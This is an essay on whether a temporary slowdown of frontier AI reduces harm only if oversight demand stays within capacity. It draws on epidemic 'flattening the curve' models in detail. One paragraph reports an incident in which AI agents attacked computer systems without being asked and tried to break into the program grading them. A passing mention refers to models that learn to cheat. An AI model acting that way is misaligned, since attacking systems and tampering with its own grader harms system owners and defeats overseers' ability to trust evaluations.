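# Does a temporary frontier-AI slowdown help only if it keeps oversight demand under capacity? The comparison with flattening an epidemic curve

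## The comparison between slowing AI and flattening an epidemic curve

Flattening the curve means slowing an epidemic, through measures such as distancing and masks, so that fewer people are seriously ill at once and hospitals can treat those who are. The phrase dates from 2007 and became a slogan in the first months of COVID-19. Since 2023, several writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it to argue that AI is advancing faster than people can test it, correct it and adapt to it. They say a slower advance would spread that work over more time, much as a slower epidemic spreads out its patients.

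Most people who recover from an infection are immune for at least a while, so an epidemic gradually runs out of people to infect. AI progress produces no such immunity, and this is the difference that matters most for a temporary slowdown. It is therefore unclear whether one would reduce the total harm from AI or only delay it.

### Two curves and a line

The usual drawing of flattening the curve plots the number of people who need hospital care over time. One curve climbs steeply to a high peak and drops quickly. A second climbs slowly, peaks later and lower, and takes longer to fall. A horizontal line marks how many patients the hospitals can treat at once, and only the first curve rises above it.

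Some invented numbers show why the line matters. Suppose a town has 100 intensive-care beds, and 1,000 of its people will each need one for a week. In a fast epidemic they fall ill over five weeks, in groups of 50, 250, 400, 250 and 50. The beds run out in the second week, and by the end 600 people have needed a bed and found none. Now let the same 1,000 people fall ill evenly over ten weeks. That makes 100 a week, and everyone gets a bed. The slower epidemic has produced exactly as many patients as the fast one. Deaths fall all the same, provided that a patient without a bed is likelier to die than a patient with one. (A slower epidemic may also infect fewer people in total, but that is a separate effect, and the drawing does not depend on it.)

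The town could also open another 100 beds and leave the epidemic alone. The fast curve would then leave 300 people without a bed instead of 600. Public-health writers call this raising the line. In 2020 it meant buying ventilators, finding staff, treating people at home and cancelling operations that could wait. In March of that year, Aaron Edlin, a professor of economics and law at Berkeley, complained that Americans were putting enormous effort into flattening the curve and too little into raising the line, and he called for 100 to 300 emergency hospitals. The two measures support each other, since a delayed peak leaves more time to build capacity.

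Flattening the curve is a compromise that accepts some spread and tries to keep it manageable, whereas a "zero COVID" policy tries to stop transmission altogether. The AI proposals divide in a similar way, since some would permanently ban certain kinds of system and others would only slow their development.

### How the comparison reached AI

AI safety researchers were already discussing COVID-19 in 2020, though mostly as a test of institutions. They had long debated whether advanced AI would arrive suddenly or in a "slow takeoff", which by one common definition means that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A slow takeoff seems safer because people would have time to learn from smaller failures, act on warning signs and agree that they have a problem. The pandemic gave governments all three chances, and most wasted them. Lessons from SARS applied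 poorly to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or build testing capacity. In March 2020 many people still dismissed the disease as a kind of flu. On this evidence, a gradual arrival of AI might not be much safer than a sudden one unless institutions improved first.

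Others replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the warning came years ahead. This is a fair reply, but it depends on having those years. Both sides treated time as an opportunity that institutions might miss. The drawing of the two curves leaves this out, because in it a flatter curve helps whether or not anyone uses the extra time well.

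*The case for slowing down AI*, a Vox article from March 2023, brought the curve into the discussion of AI by setting out "how to flatten the curve of AI progress" (Samuel, 2023). The comparison came from Ajeya Cotra, then an AI analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, whom Samuel had interviewed. In her comparison, more investment in safety would slow AI and prevent a spike in progress that society could not absorb, just as quarantine had slowed the virus and kept a spike in cases from overwhelming hospitals. The capacity limit here is society's ability to adapt, which covers far more than checking AI systems.

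Samuel's article also contains three scenarios that bear directly on temporary slowdowns. Suppose that transformative AI, meaning AI able to automate the human work behind science and the economy, could be 20 years away. AI might shoot upward over the next two years. Or developers might stop all work on capabilities for 18 years, resume, and see the same two-year spike at the end. Or AI might improve gradually over the whole 20 years. Cotra preferred gradual improvement. The long pause worried her, because computing hardware would keep getting better in the meantime and AI might then advance even faster than before. (Writers on AI call this an overhang: unused computing power or ideas that pile up during a slowdown and speed up what follows.)

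So the comparison came from the start with a warning against one kind of temporary measure, but Cotra did not oppose pausing. In her ideal world, developers would stop for five to ten years while society got used to existing systems and researchers studied them until they were learning little more. Developers would then make AI slightly more powerful and stop again. In the frightening scenario, they instead return to full speed when the pause ends.

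### The 2026 case for pacing

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of AI companies were making a related argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, proposed slowing the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up (Amodei, 2026). He is concerned with a similar gap between how fast a danger grows and how fast people can deal with it, though he does not compare AI with an epidemic.

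Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer of 2026, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its developers' intentions, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

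He had not wanted a slowdown in 2023, he writes, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to learn about the alignment of dangerous systems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures that researchers need to understand, and he argues that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

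People who favoured slowing down in 2023 saw a year of delay differently. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, told Samuel that there was plenty of research to do on existing systems, beginning with what was going on inside them. Cotra thought the objection would have been stronger ten years earlier. Both camps were in effect arguing about the value of a year's delay, and both assumed that it depends on the work done during that year. In the epidemic comparison, this is an argument for raising hospital capacity. A slowdown that only spread out the same load, without making anyone better able to handle it, would not meet Amodei's test.

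Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with Amodei, while critics suspected the call was a bid for market position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya called the essay a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The motive matters for politics, but it is not evidence of whether pacing would work.

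The epidemic comparison returned in November, when Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described pacing as "flattening the curve" of AI progress. He contrasted it with a pause, which he considers a blunder because AI work would resume later from a worse position. He gives three examples of overload. Cyberdefenders may still be struggling with one powerful model when a freely available equivalent appears. A legislature may need longer to pass a bill than developers need to produce a new generation of models. Quarterly safety reports can miss what happens between reports. Leicht also thinks slower progress could spare the industry harsher rules, because defenders and institutions would have time to cope without them.

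In a second essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also rejected a pause, calling stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" and citing the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. Many years of slowdown implies a much larger backlog of work than a year or two does, so if Lifland is right, a short slowdown would end with most of that work still undone.

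### What the terms mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the rate at which their capabilities advance, though it need not be a policy's stated aim. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* includes both direct efforts to go slower and rules that require proof of safety before certain work goes ahead, since those rules also slow the work. A pause is a slowdown in which the rate is zero. Lifting a restriction means ending it completely, so that the earlier rate of progress returns. Cotra's small steps between long stops would not count as lifting.

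Oversight demand is the evaluation, monitoring, repair and incident response that AI systems require in a given period. This includes testing a new model for dangerous abilities, watching agents while they work, retraining a model that has learned to cheat, and cleaning up after an attack. Some of this demand remains during a pause because people keep using existing models. Oversight capacity is how much of this work people, institutions and tools can do well in the same period. Approving a model after a hurried test therefore does not meet the demand. Overflow is the demand that exceeds capacity, and it corresponds to the 600 people without beds.

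A society can have the ability to slow AI without the ability to oversee it, and vice versa. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes three abilities: developing new capabilities safely, tracking and forecasting how risky they are, and holding development back when safety requires it. A slowdown uses the third. Oversight capacity depends mainly on the first two, and a slowdown does not automatically increase either.

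### Three claims inside one question

"A slowdown helps only if it keeps oversight demand under capacity" sounds like a single claim. People who find the hospital picture convincing usually believe three:

1. Staying under capacity is sufficient. If a slowdown keeps demand below the line, total harm falls.
2. Staying under capacity is necessary. If demand still crosses the line, the slowdown does no good.
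3. The benefit survives lifting. Total harm is still lower once the restriction has ended and its aftermath has played out.

In all three, "help" means reducing total harm, counted from the start of the slowdown until well after it ends, compared with what would have happened without it. By this measure, a slowdown that delays a disaster from 2027 to 2029 does not help, although people may have good reasons to want the two extra years.

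Each claim can be false independently of the others. The first is false if serious harm can come from a system that competent people examined with time to spare, or if the slowdown does more harm than it prevents. Advocates of pacing also recognize that delay can do harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. The second claim, which is the literal meaning of "only if", is false if a smaller overflow is better than a larger one, or if the delay produces something valuable, such as a research result, while the overseers are still overloaded. The third is false if the postponed demand returns at its old height as soon as the restriction ends.

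### What the comparison takes for granted

Hospitals can measure demand by counting patients, since each takes up one bed, but oversight demand has no such unit. Anyone who wants to keep it below capacity first has to define what to count, and it is not obvious that every new model adds a full load. A 2023 dispute about the economy shows the difficulty. One side held that society needs five to ten years to absorb a shock on the scale of ChatGPT, and that the computing power used to train the largest models should therefore grow by no more than about 58 per cent a year, a doubling every 18 months. The other side answered that companies skip older models and adjust once, to the newest. That argument applies only partly to oversight. Some of the work ends when people stop using a system, but a model can do damage in the months before its successor replaces it.

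For the comparison to hold, the capacity line also has to stay roughly where it is, or at least move independently of the curve. That is a tolerable simplification in an epidemic, because a virus does not add hospital capacity as it spreads. AI progress, however, may well change oversight capacity in either direction. More capable systems might take over part of the checking. They might also become harder to check, as Leicht expects if AI systems rapidly build their own successors and human experts can no longer follow what is happening. A slowdown could therefore delay some of the tools that overseers would have used, along with the systems they have to oversee.

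The comparison also assumes that overflow causes extra harm, beyond what the same systems would have caused under proper oversight. When hospitals overflow, patients who could have lived die because there is no bed for them, and the harm grows roughly with the number of such patients. With AI, the harm may depend much more on what the neglected system can do. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did little damage, and Amodei fears similar behaviour from more capable agents. A thousand unexamined weak systems could do less harm than a single strong one, in which case the amount by which oversight demand exceeds capacity would be a poor guide to the harm.

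Finally, something has to make the danger recede. The flattened curve in the drawing eventually falls because the epidemic runs short of people to infect, but nothing in the drawing explains why oversight demand would fall. If demand keeps climbing, a slowdown only delays the point at which it exceeds capacity, unless capacity also rises or the systems come to need less oversight.

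## What a temporary measure does to the total number of infections

In the invented town, the slow epidemic made exactly as many people ill as the fast one. Slowing a real epidemic can also change how many people catch the disease. This section leaves hospitals out for now and assumes that every infection does the same harm whenever it happens. If a government restricts contact for a while and then lifts the restrictions completely, the total number of infections may end up much lower than without the measure, or almost the same, depending largely on when the measure starts and how strict it is.

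### The SIR model

Most work on this problem uses the SIR model, which goes back to a 1927 paper by William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick. It divides a population into three groups. S is the share of people who are susceptible, I is the share who are infected and can infect others, and R is the share who have recovered and are immune. The shares always add up to 1, and three equations describe how they change over time:

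- **dS/dt = −βSI.** Susceptible people catch the disease from infected people. If everyone mixes at random, such meetings happen in proportion to S times I. The number β (beta) is the rate at which one infected person would pass on the disease if everyone else were susceptible.
- **dI/dt = βSI − γI.** New infections enlarge the infected group and recoveries shrink it. The number γ (gamma) is the recovery rate, so an infection lasts 1/γ on average. If γ is 1/7 per day, people stay infectious for a week.
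- **dR/dt = γI.** People who leave the infected group join the recovered group and stay there.

The last equation contains the assumption that matters most here. Nobody returns from R to S, so the susceptible share can only fall. (Diseases without lasting immunity need a different model.)

At the start of an epidemic, almost everyone is susceptible, and an infected person infects on average β others per day for 1/γ days, or β/γ in total. This ratio is the basic reproduction number, R0, which is unrelated to the recovered share R. Later, some of the people an infected person meets are already immune, so the average falls to R0 × S. If R0 is 2 and 60 per cent of people are still susceptible, each case leads to 1.2 new ones.

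### Herd immunity and overshoot

Infections stop growing when dI/dt = I(βS − γ) reaches zero, which happens when S = γ/β = 1/R0. Each case then causes exactly one more, and as S falls further, each causes less than one. The share of people no longer susceptible at that point is 1 − 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. For R0 = 2 it is 50 per cent.

The review *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases* (2025) points out that many new cases may occur after the population reaches this threshold, because so many people are already infected by then. In the SIR model, the threshold coincides with the peak of the epidemic. With R0 = 2, about 15 per cent of the population is infected at that moment. They infect slightly fewer people than their own number, those people infect fewer still, and these later infections add up to almost 30 per cent of the population before the epidemic ends.

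The exact total comes from dividing the second equation by the first, which removes time:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0·S)

Integrating this shows that S + I − ln(S)/R0 keeps the same value throughout the epidemic. At the start S is almost 1 and I is almost 0, so that value is 1. At the end I is 0 again and S has settled at some final level. If z is the share of people who have caught the disease by then, the final level of S is 1 − z, and rearranging gives the final-size equation:

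z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

Because z appears on both sides of the equation, one has to solve it numerically. For R0 = 2, z is 0.797, so about 80 per cent of people catch the disease if nobody intervenes, although 50 per cent would have been enough for herd immunity. The difference, about 30 per cent of the population, is the overshoot.

This result depends on the rates β and γ only through their ratio, so an epidemic that ran at half the speed with the same R0 would infect just as many people. A temporary measure can reduce the total because it lowers β without changing γ.

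The overshoot varies with R0, but less than one might expect:

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Final size with no measures | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19% |
| 10 | 90% | almost 100% | 10% |

Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* that the overshoot, the share of the population infected after the peak, never exceeds 29.84 per cent. They wrote the overshoot as 1/R0 minus the final susceptible share, used the final-size equation to eliminate R0, and maximised the result. The maximum occurs at R0 = 2.151, where about five people in six catch the disease. The overshoot is smaller for less contagious diseases because they infect fewer people altogether, and for much more contagious ones because they infect nearly everyone before the peak.

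They also compared the theory with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, a city that did little to slow the virus. From an early R0 of about 2.3 they expected an overshoot of 29 per cent, and antibody surveys suggested 30 per cent. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the overshoot is the final size minus the threshold, and the model overestimated both by a similar amount. With R0 = 2.3 it puts the threshold at 57 per cent and the final size at 86 per cent, whereas in Manaus infections peaked when about 36 per cent of people had caught the virus and the wave ended at about 66 per cent. The sizes in the table are therefore more useful for showing how the mechanism works than as forecasts for a real city.

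### The most that a lifted measure can save

Suppose a government cuts transmission for a finite time and then lets it return to its old level. *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?* (Bliman and Duprez, 2020) explains that the susceptible share of the population must still end at or below 1/R0, however strict the measure is and whenever it happens. If more than 1/R0 of the population were still susceptible after the restrictions ended, then even if infections were rare, each remaining case would infect more than one person on average and the epidemic would grow again.

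With R0 = 2, this means that at least half the population eventually catches the disease, whatever the government did in the meantime. If it does nothing, 80 per cent catch it. A measure that is later lifted can therefore prevent at most the difference, the overshoot, which is 30 per cent of the population. By the bound of Nguyen and colleagues, the overshoot is no larger for any other R0, and for a disease with R0 = 10 it is only 10 per cent.

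Even this limited saving depends on immunity. When the restrictions end, β returns to its original value, and the lasting difference from the start of the epidemic is that some people are now immune. If enough people are immune, infections keep falling and the people whom the measure protected stay uninfected. Otherwise, many of them catch the disease in a second wave.

The same floor appears when people protect themselves without a government order. *The complex interplay between risk tolerance and the spread of infectious diseases* models a population in which some people take precautions sooner than others. With R0 = 2, more cautious people or more effective precautions can reduce the share of the population infected to 50 per cent, but no further.

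Total infections can stay below the floor in three ways, each of which breaks an assumption of the model. A vaccine makes people immune without infecting them. Lasting changes in behaviour, or better public-health measures introduced in the meantime, can leave R0 lower than before, so lifting the temporary measure does not fully restore the old conditions. Finally, a strict measure may eliminate the disease locally. In the SIR equations the infected share can shrink towards zero but never reaches it, so some infection always remains to start the next wave. In a real population the number of infected people can reach zero, because the last case can recover without infecting anyone. Kollepara, Chisholm and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical dilemma arises from optimizing interventions for epidemics in heterogeneous populations*, note that Australia, New Zealand and several other places eliminated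 COVID-19 before reaching herd immunity. Such a population remains susceptible, so it has to keep the disease out until it has a vaccine.

### Why an early, strict measure can achieve so little

When the 2009 influenza pandemic first spread beyond Mexico, many schools closed after their first case. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* (Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller, 2021) uses these closures to show what can go wrong with an early measure. When the schools reopened, almost as many pupils were susceptible as before, so a newly introduced infection could cause an outbreak nearly as large as the one the closure had postponed. The schools gained time to prepare and learn about the disease, but the epidemic itself changed very little.

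Fujiwara, Onaga and colleagues (2021), in *Analytical estimation of maximum fraction of infected individuals with one-shot non-pharmaceutical intervention*, examined a case that puts numbers on this. The disease has an R0 of 2 and an infectious period of seven days, and one person in a thousand is infected at the start. A measure lasting 60 days brings the reproduction number down to 0.7, enough to make infections fall at once. Only the starting date varies. Their equations give these approximate results:

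| Start of the 60-day measure | Already infected by then | Final size |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 80% |
| Day 12 | 1% | 79% |
| Day 30 | 12% | 72% |
| Day 43 | 39% | 53% |
| Day 61 | 70% | 73% |

During a 60-day measure that starts on day 12, infections fall by more than nine-tenths, but fewer than 3 per cent of people have become immune by the time it ends. The epidemic then regrows and runs almost its full course about 80 days late. Starting the same measure on day 43, a few days before the epidemic would have peaked, removes most of the overshoot. Starting on day 61 is too late, because most of the overshoot has already happened.

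Ketcheson (2021) explains this pattern in *Optimal control of an SIR epidemic through finite-time non-pharmaceutical intervention*. At any moment, one can calculate the share of people who would never be infected if all restrictions ended then. This share stays constant without restrictions and rises under them at a rate proportional to the number of people currently infected. For a given reduction in contact, the current number of susceptible people does not affect this rate. Restrictions prevent transmission from people who are currently infected, so they prevent little transmission when few people are infected.

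In a city of a million people with the disease just described, one day of total lockdown at the peak would spare about 15,000 people from ever catching it. The same lockdown with only 1,000 people infected would spare about 90. Nearly everyone else it protected that day would catch the disease later.

Ketcheson proves that if restrictions have no downsides and must end by a fixed date, the best policy is to do nothing until a certain moment and then apply the strictest possible measure until the end. Bliman, Duprez and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal immunity control by social distancing for the SIR epidemic model*, also worked out the best policy within a fixed period. Both results concern only total infections and assume that no vaccine or treatment is coming, so neither supports waiting in general. Di Lauro and colleagues recommend acting early if better treatments or other measures are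 on the way, because an early start delays infections the most.

### The best single measure

Bliman and Duprez removed the fixed end date. In their model, the government chooses when to begin and can vary the strictness from day to day, subject to a maximum strictness and a maximum duration. Their main theorem is that exactly one policy minimizes the total number of infections, which is to begin at one particular time and stay at maximum strictness for the full duration without a break. Spreading the effort out or building up to it gradually always leads to more infections.

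The best time to begin a total lockdown is when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold. The infected share is then at its peak, and the lockdown prevents the transmission that would have produced the overshoot. A partial lockdown should begin a little earlier, because people still catch the disease while it lasts. Atias and Assaf (2024), in *Optimal reduction of an epidemic outbreak size via temporary quarantine*, found that a very short partial quarantine should begin at the threshold and a longer one should begin sooner. Their result extends to populations in which some people have many more contacts than others, which is important because the basic model's assumption of random mixing is one of its least realistic parts.

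Bliman and Duprez illustrated their theorem with estimates for France in the spring of 2020, when R0 was about 2.9 and the lockdown cut transmission by about 77 per cent. In their model, 93 per cent of people would have caught the virus without a lockdown. An equally strict lockdown, timed optimally, would have reduced this to 78 per cent if it lasted 30 days, 70 per cent for 60 days and 67 per cent for 90 days. The third month adds little because the total is already close to the herd immunity threshold of about 66 per cent.

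A longer measure can bring the total number of infections as close to the threshold as one likes, but only if it cuts transmission enough, by at least 44 per cent in the French example. A weaker measure leaves some overshoot even if it lasts for years.

The same critical strictness allows a quite different policy, which Kollepara and colleagues studied. Instead of a short, severe measure near the peak, a government could impose a moderate one from the start and keep it until infections have almost died out. If it picks the strictness correctly, the slower epidemic ends by itself just as the population reaches the herd immunity threshold for normal conditions. Lifting the measure then causes no second wave. To find the right strictness, one takes the final-size equation with the reduced reproduction number and requires the final susceptible share to be 1/R0. The necessary cut in transmission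 is

c = 1 − ln(R0)/(R0 − 1)

For R0 = 2, the reduction in transmission that minimises total infections is about 31 per cent. A weaker measure leaves some overshoot. A much stricter one prevents more infections while it lasts but leaves too many people susceptible when it ends, so the final total can be higher than under the weak measure, with more social disruption.

The 60-day measure that began on day 12 failed because it was strict enough to stop immunity from building up and then ended before anything else had changed, not because it started early. A moderate early measure avoids this, but it has to last through an entire slow epidemic, and the government has to know R0 well enough to set it correctly. Kollepara and colleagues acknowledge that a government would first have to observe the epidemic for a while to estimate R0, and they give a corrected formula for a delayed start.

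The best short measure has a more serious drawback. In the French example, it begins around 18 May, a week after France started to relax its actual lockdown. By then almost 30 per cent of the population, about twenty million people, would have been infected at the same time. Bliman and Duprez conclude that such a strategy would not be sustainable.

In at least some cases, a government can avoid much of that peak with only a modest increase in total infections. *Analysis of non pharmaceutical interventions with SIR epidemic models* (Rozán, Kuperman and Bouzat, 2026) compares the best starting time for each aim. In one example, R0 is 1.8 and a single measure cuts transmission by 30 per cent for four infectious periods. Total infections are lowest if the measure begins when about 30 per cent of people have caught the disease. In that case 63 per cent are eventually infected, against about 74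 per cent with no measure. The peak is lowest if the measure begins much earlier, when about 12 per cent have caught it. Compared with the later start, this raises total infections only to 66 per cent and cuts the highest number of people infected at once by almost half.

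## How limited hospital capacity changes the answer

When hospital beds are limited, some infections do more harm than others, because deaths depend on how many people are ill at the same time as well as on how many fall ill in total.

### A town with too few beds

The following example is an illustration, and its death rates are assumptions. An epidemic with R0 = 2 reaches a town of 100,000 people, and 79,700 of them catch the disease. One in a hundred of these, or 797 people, needs intensive care. Half of the patients who get a bed die, and so do 90 per cent of those who do not. If u is the share of patients who find no bed, then

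deaths = 797 × (0.5 + 0.4u)

| People infected | Patients who find no bed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 79,700 | 80% | 654 |
| 79,700 | 40% | 526 |
| 79,700 | none | 399 |
| 50,000 | none | 250 |

Moving from the first row to the second saves 128 lives, although 319 people still find no bed. A bed improves a patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, whether that patient is the first to gain one or the last. Halving the overflow therefore brings half the benefit of eliminating it, so in this town a measure can help even if demand stays above capacity.

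Staying under capacity is better still. It saves 255 lives compared with the first row, though 399 people still die. In the last row, infections also stop at the herd immunity threshold, which saves another 149 lives. Preventing infections helps even if the bed shortage is as bad as before. If 50,000 people are infected and 80 per cent of the severely ill still have no bed, 410 people die. That is 244 fewer than in the first row, and nearly as good as finding a bed for everyone.

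The benefit of a bed depends on the gap between the death rates with and without one. If 60 per cent of patients without a bed died, instead of 90 per cent, moving from the first row to the second would save only 32 lives.

A measure that only postpones the peak, like the early school closures of 2009, leaves about as many patients without a bed. It saves very few people unless the town uses the delay to add beds or improve treatment.

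### Report 9: half the deaths, eight times the capacity

The best-known forecast of hospital overload in the pandemic was Imperial College London's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9, published on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated individual people in Britain and the United States infecting one another at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. With an R0 of 2.4 and no change in behaviour, 81 per cent of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. At the peak, patients would need more than 30 times as many critical-care beds as either country had.

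Ferguson and colleagues then tested temporary measures that would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The most effective combination had people with symptoms isolate at home, their households quarantine with them, and people over 70 reduce their contacts. The measures lasted three months, or four for the over-70s. They cut peak demand for critical care by two-thirds and halved deaths, but peak demand was still about eight times what hospitals could provide with surge capacity.

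If the model is right, a temporary measure could have prevented roughly a quarter of a million deaths in Britain even while demand far exceeded hospital capacity. That counts heavily against the claim that staying under capacity is necessary. However, deaths fall in the model because fewer people catch the virus and because the measures protect the people most likely to die of it, not because beds are freed. Report 9 assumes that half of critical-care patients die, whether or not hospitals are full, and its figure of 510,000 deaths explicitly excludes the effects of overload.

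Ferguson and colleagues did not consider this good enough, because it still meant hundreds of thousands of deaths and overwhelmed hospitals. They preferred suppression, which brings the reproduction number below 1 and keeps case numbers low. They expected the virus to rebound quickly if restrictions were relaxed, so suppression would have to continue, perhaps with short breaks, until a vaccine could replace it in 18 months or more.

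### Filling the box

*Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint* (Miclo, Spiro and Weibull, 2020) models the least burdensome way to keep the number of infected people from ever exceeding the level at which intensive care is full. It measures a policy's burden as the reduction in transmission added up over time, so halving transmission for two weeks is as burdensome as stopping it for one. The model counts no harm from infections below the limit.

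They proved that the cheapest policy has three phases:

1. The government does nothing until infections reach the limit.
2. It locks down abruptly, just hard enough that each case infects one other person, and then eases the restrictions bit by bit. Infections stay level at the limit. Because more and more people are immune, contacts can increase without pushing infections up.
3. It lifts all restrictions when the population reaches the herd immunity threshold.

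Miclo and colleagues call this "filling the box", after the rectangle that the second phase fills on a graph of infections over time. They contrast it with the usual idea of flattening the curve, in which a constant restriction holds down the whole epidemic. Constant restriction leaves beds empty before and after the peak, which in their model means the government is restricting people more than it needs to.

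The length of the second phase follows from the SIR equations. While infections are level at a limit L, people recover at the rate γL, and newly infected people replace them. The susceptible share therefore falls by γL per unit of time until it reaches 1/R0. If it stood at S₁ when the lockdown began, the phase lasts

(S₁ − 1/R0) / (γL)

Suppose that R0 is 2, an infection lasts a week on average, and hospital beds are full when 1 per cent of the population is infected. The epidemic reaches this limit while about 98 per cent of people are still susceptible. If restrictions then hold infections at the limit, the susceptible share falls by one percentage point a week and takes 48 weeks to reach 50 per cent. About 59 per cent of people eventually catch the disease, compared with 80 per cent with no measures. A policy designed only to protect hospitals also removes most of the overshoot, because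 few people are infected when the restrictions end.

Doubling the number of beds cuts the second phase from 48 weeks to 23, which shortens the restrictions. It also slightly increases the overshoot, raising the final share infected to about 63 per cent.

The advice to do nothing at first is the most surprising part of the result. Miclo and colleagues write that an early slowdown "would postpone the problem at a cost but without benefit". They acknowledge that this conclusion depends on what their model leaves out. They say earlier action could be worthwhile if hospitals can add beds or find better treatments in the meantime, or if the government can learn more about the disease (provided the restrictions do not distort what it observes). It could also be worthwhile if mild restrictions cost very little, if harm rises gradually with the number infected, or if infections below the limit do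 harm and a vaccine is on its way. Several of these conditions held in 2020.

In *Exploring epidemic control policies using nonlinear programming and mathematical models*, Montes-Olivas, Kucharski and colleagues (2025) found much the same plan with a numerical method. Restrictions tighten rapidly at or shortly before the limit, then ease until the epidemic would shrink without them. The researchers doubt that a real government could adjust restrictions so finely, and suggest a series of stages instead. A government that is unsure how well its measures will work may also have to start well before the limit.

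### When a small overflow is worth accepting

*Optimal trade-off between economic activity and health during an epidemic* (Andersson, Erlanson and colleagues, 2020), which Spiro also co-wrote, appeared the same month and treats the limit less strictly. In its model, everybody is eventually infected, so a slower epidemic cannot reduce total infections. The government chooses one speed of spread at the start and keeps to it. Health suffers only while new infections exceed capacity, and the loss is proportional to the excess. A slower epidemic disrupts the economy for longer.

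For a government that cares only about health, every speed that keeps infections under capacity is equally good. If it also gives the economy some weight, and longer disruption does more damage, the best peak is always at or above capacity. In an example with equal weights on health and the economy, the best peak is about a quarter above capacity. With only 5 per cent of the weight on the economy, it is practically at capacity.

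A peak slightly above hospital capacity leaves few people without care, and only briefly, whereas avoiding it means longer restrictions for everyone. Andersson and colleagues acknowledge that a slower epidemic could be better if people become immune, if infections below capacity do harm, or if a vaccine may arrive. Readers may also reject their weights. But if total harm includes harm from the restrictions themselves, the policy with the least total harm may include some overflow. Miclo and colleagues could not have found such a policy, because their model allows no overflow.

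### Peaks, patient-days and bad timing

The height of the peak is an imperfect measure of overload. A hospital with 100 beds might need 150 for ten weeks in one epidemic, and in another need 250 for a single week and fewer than 100 the rest of the time. The first epidemic has the lower peak, but it produces 500 patient-weeks without a bed, compared with 150 in the second.

In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) derived the policy that minimises an epidemic's peak when a measure can last only for a fixed time. However, they consider the total number of person-days above capacity a better guide to the strain on hospitals. If a government can bring the peak under capacity, the distinction does not matter. If it cannot, it may do better to accept a slightly higher peak and then stop transmission as completely as possible.

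The number of hospital beds also affects what a government should aim for. With plenty of beds, only the top of the curve exceeds capacity, and minimising overload is almost the same as minimising the peak. When there are very few, nearly the whole epidemic exceeds capacity, so almost every severely ill patient goes without a bed and the main way to reduce overload is to reduce total infections. Britain was probably near this second case in March 2020 if Report 9 was right that demand would reach 30 times supply.

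The policy that minimises the peak starts by holding infections level and ends by cutting transmission to zero. Morris and colleagues illustrate it with an R0 of 3, an infectious period of 14 days and a measure that lasts 28 days. The measure lowers the share of the population infected at the peak from about 30 per cent to below 15 per cent. A simpler measure of constant strictness does almost as well.

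These results depend on starting the measure at the right moment, while infections are growing almost exponentially. If it starts a week late, the peak can be barely lower than with no measure. Starting a week early also loses much of the benefit, because a large second wave follows. But that wave is slower and smaller than the one a late measure fails to prevent, and it comes later, so the government has time to correct its mistake.

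Filling the box has the same weakness. In the example with a limit of 1 per cent, infections are multiplying by about two and a half each week when they reach the limit, so a government that locked down one week late would have about two and a half times as many patients as its hospitals could take.

Morris and colleagues therefore advise against attempting the optimal policy. They found that if a weak measure lowers R0 by a quarter throughout the epidemic, the success of a stronger temporary measure depends much less on when it starts. The weak measure adds little if the stronger one is timed perfectly, but a government cannot count on that. They recommend acting early and strongly, and keeping some restrictions in place if possible.

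A government could time lockdowns by the number of patients in hospital, without having to predict the right date. Van Yperen, Campillo-Funollet and colleagues (2022), in *A hospital demand and capacity intervention approach for COVID-19 in the UK*, simulated lockdowns that begin when COVID-19 patients in hospital reach 0.12 per cent of the population and end when the number drops to a chosen fraction of that level. Another lockdown begins if the number climbs back to 0.12 per cent.

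With R0 = 1.5 and no lockdowns, 1.54 per cent of the population of England dies in this model. That falls to 1.26 per cent if each lockdown ends when the number of patients drops to a quarter of the trigger level, and to 1.31 per cent if it ends at half. As in Report 9, the death rate in hospital stays the same however full the hospitals are, so lockdowns save lives only by preventing infections. The model therefore captures how triggers change the size of an epidemic, but not the benefit of keeping beds free.

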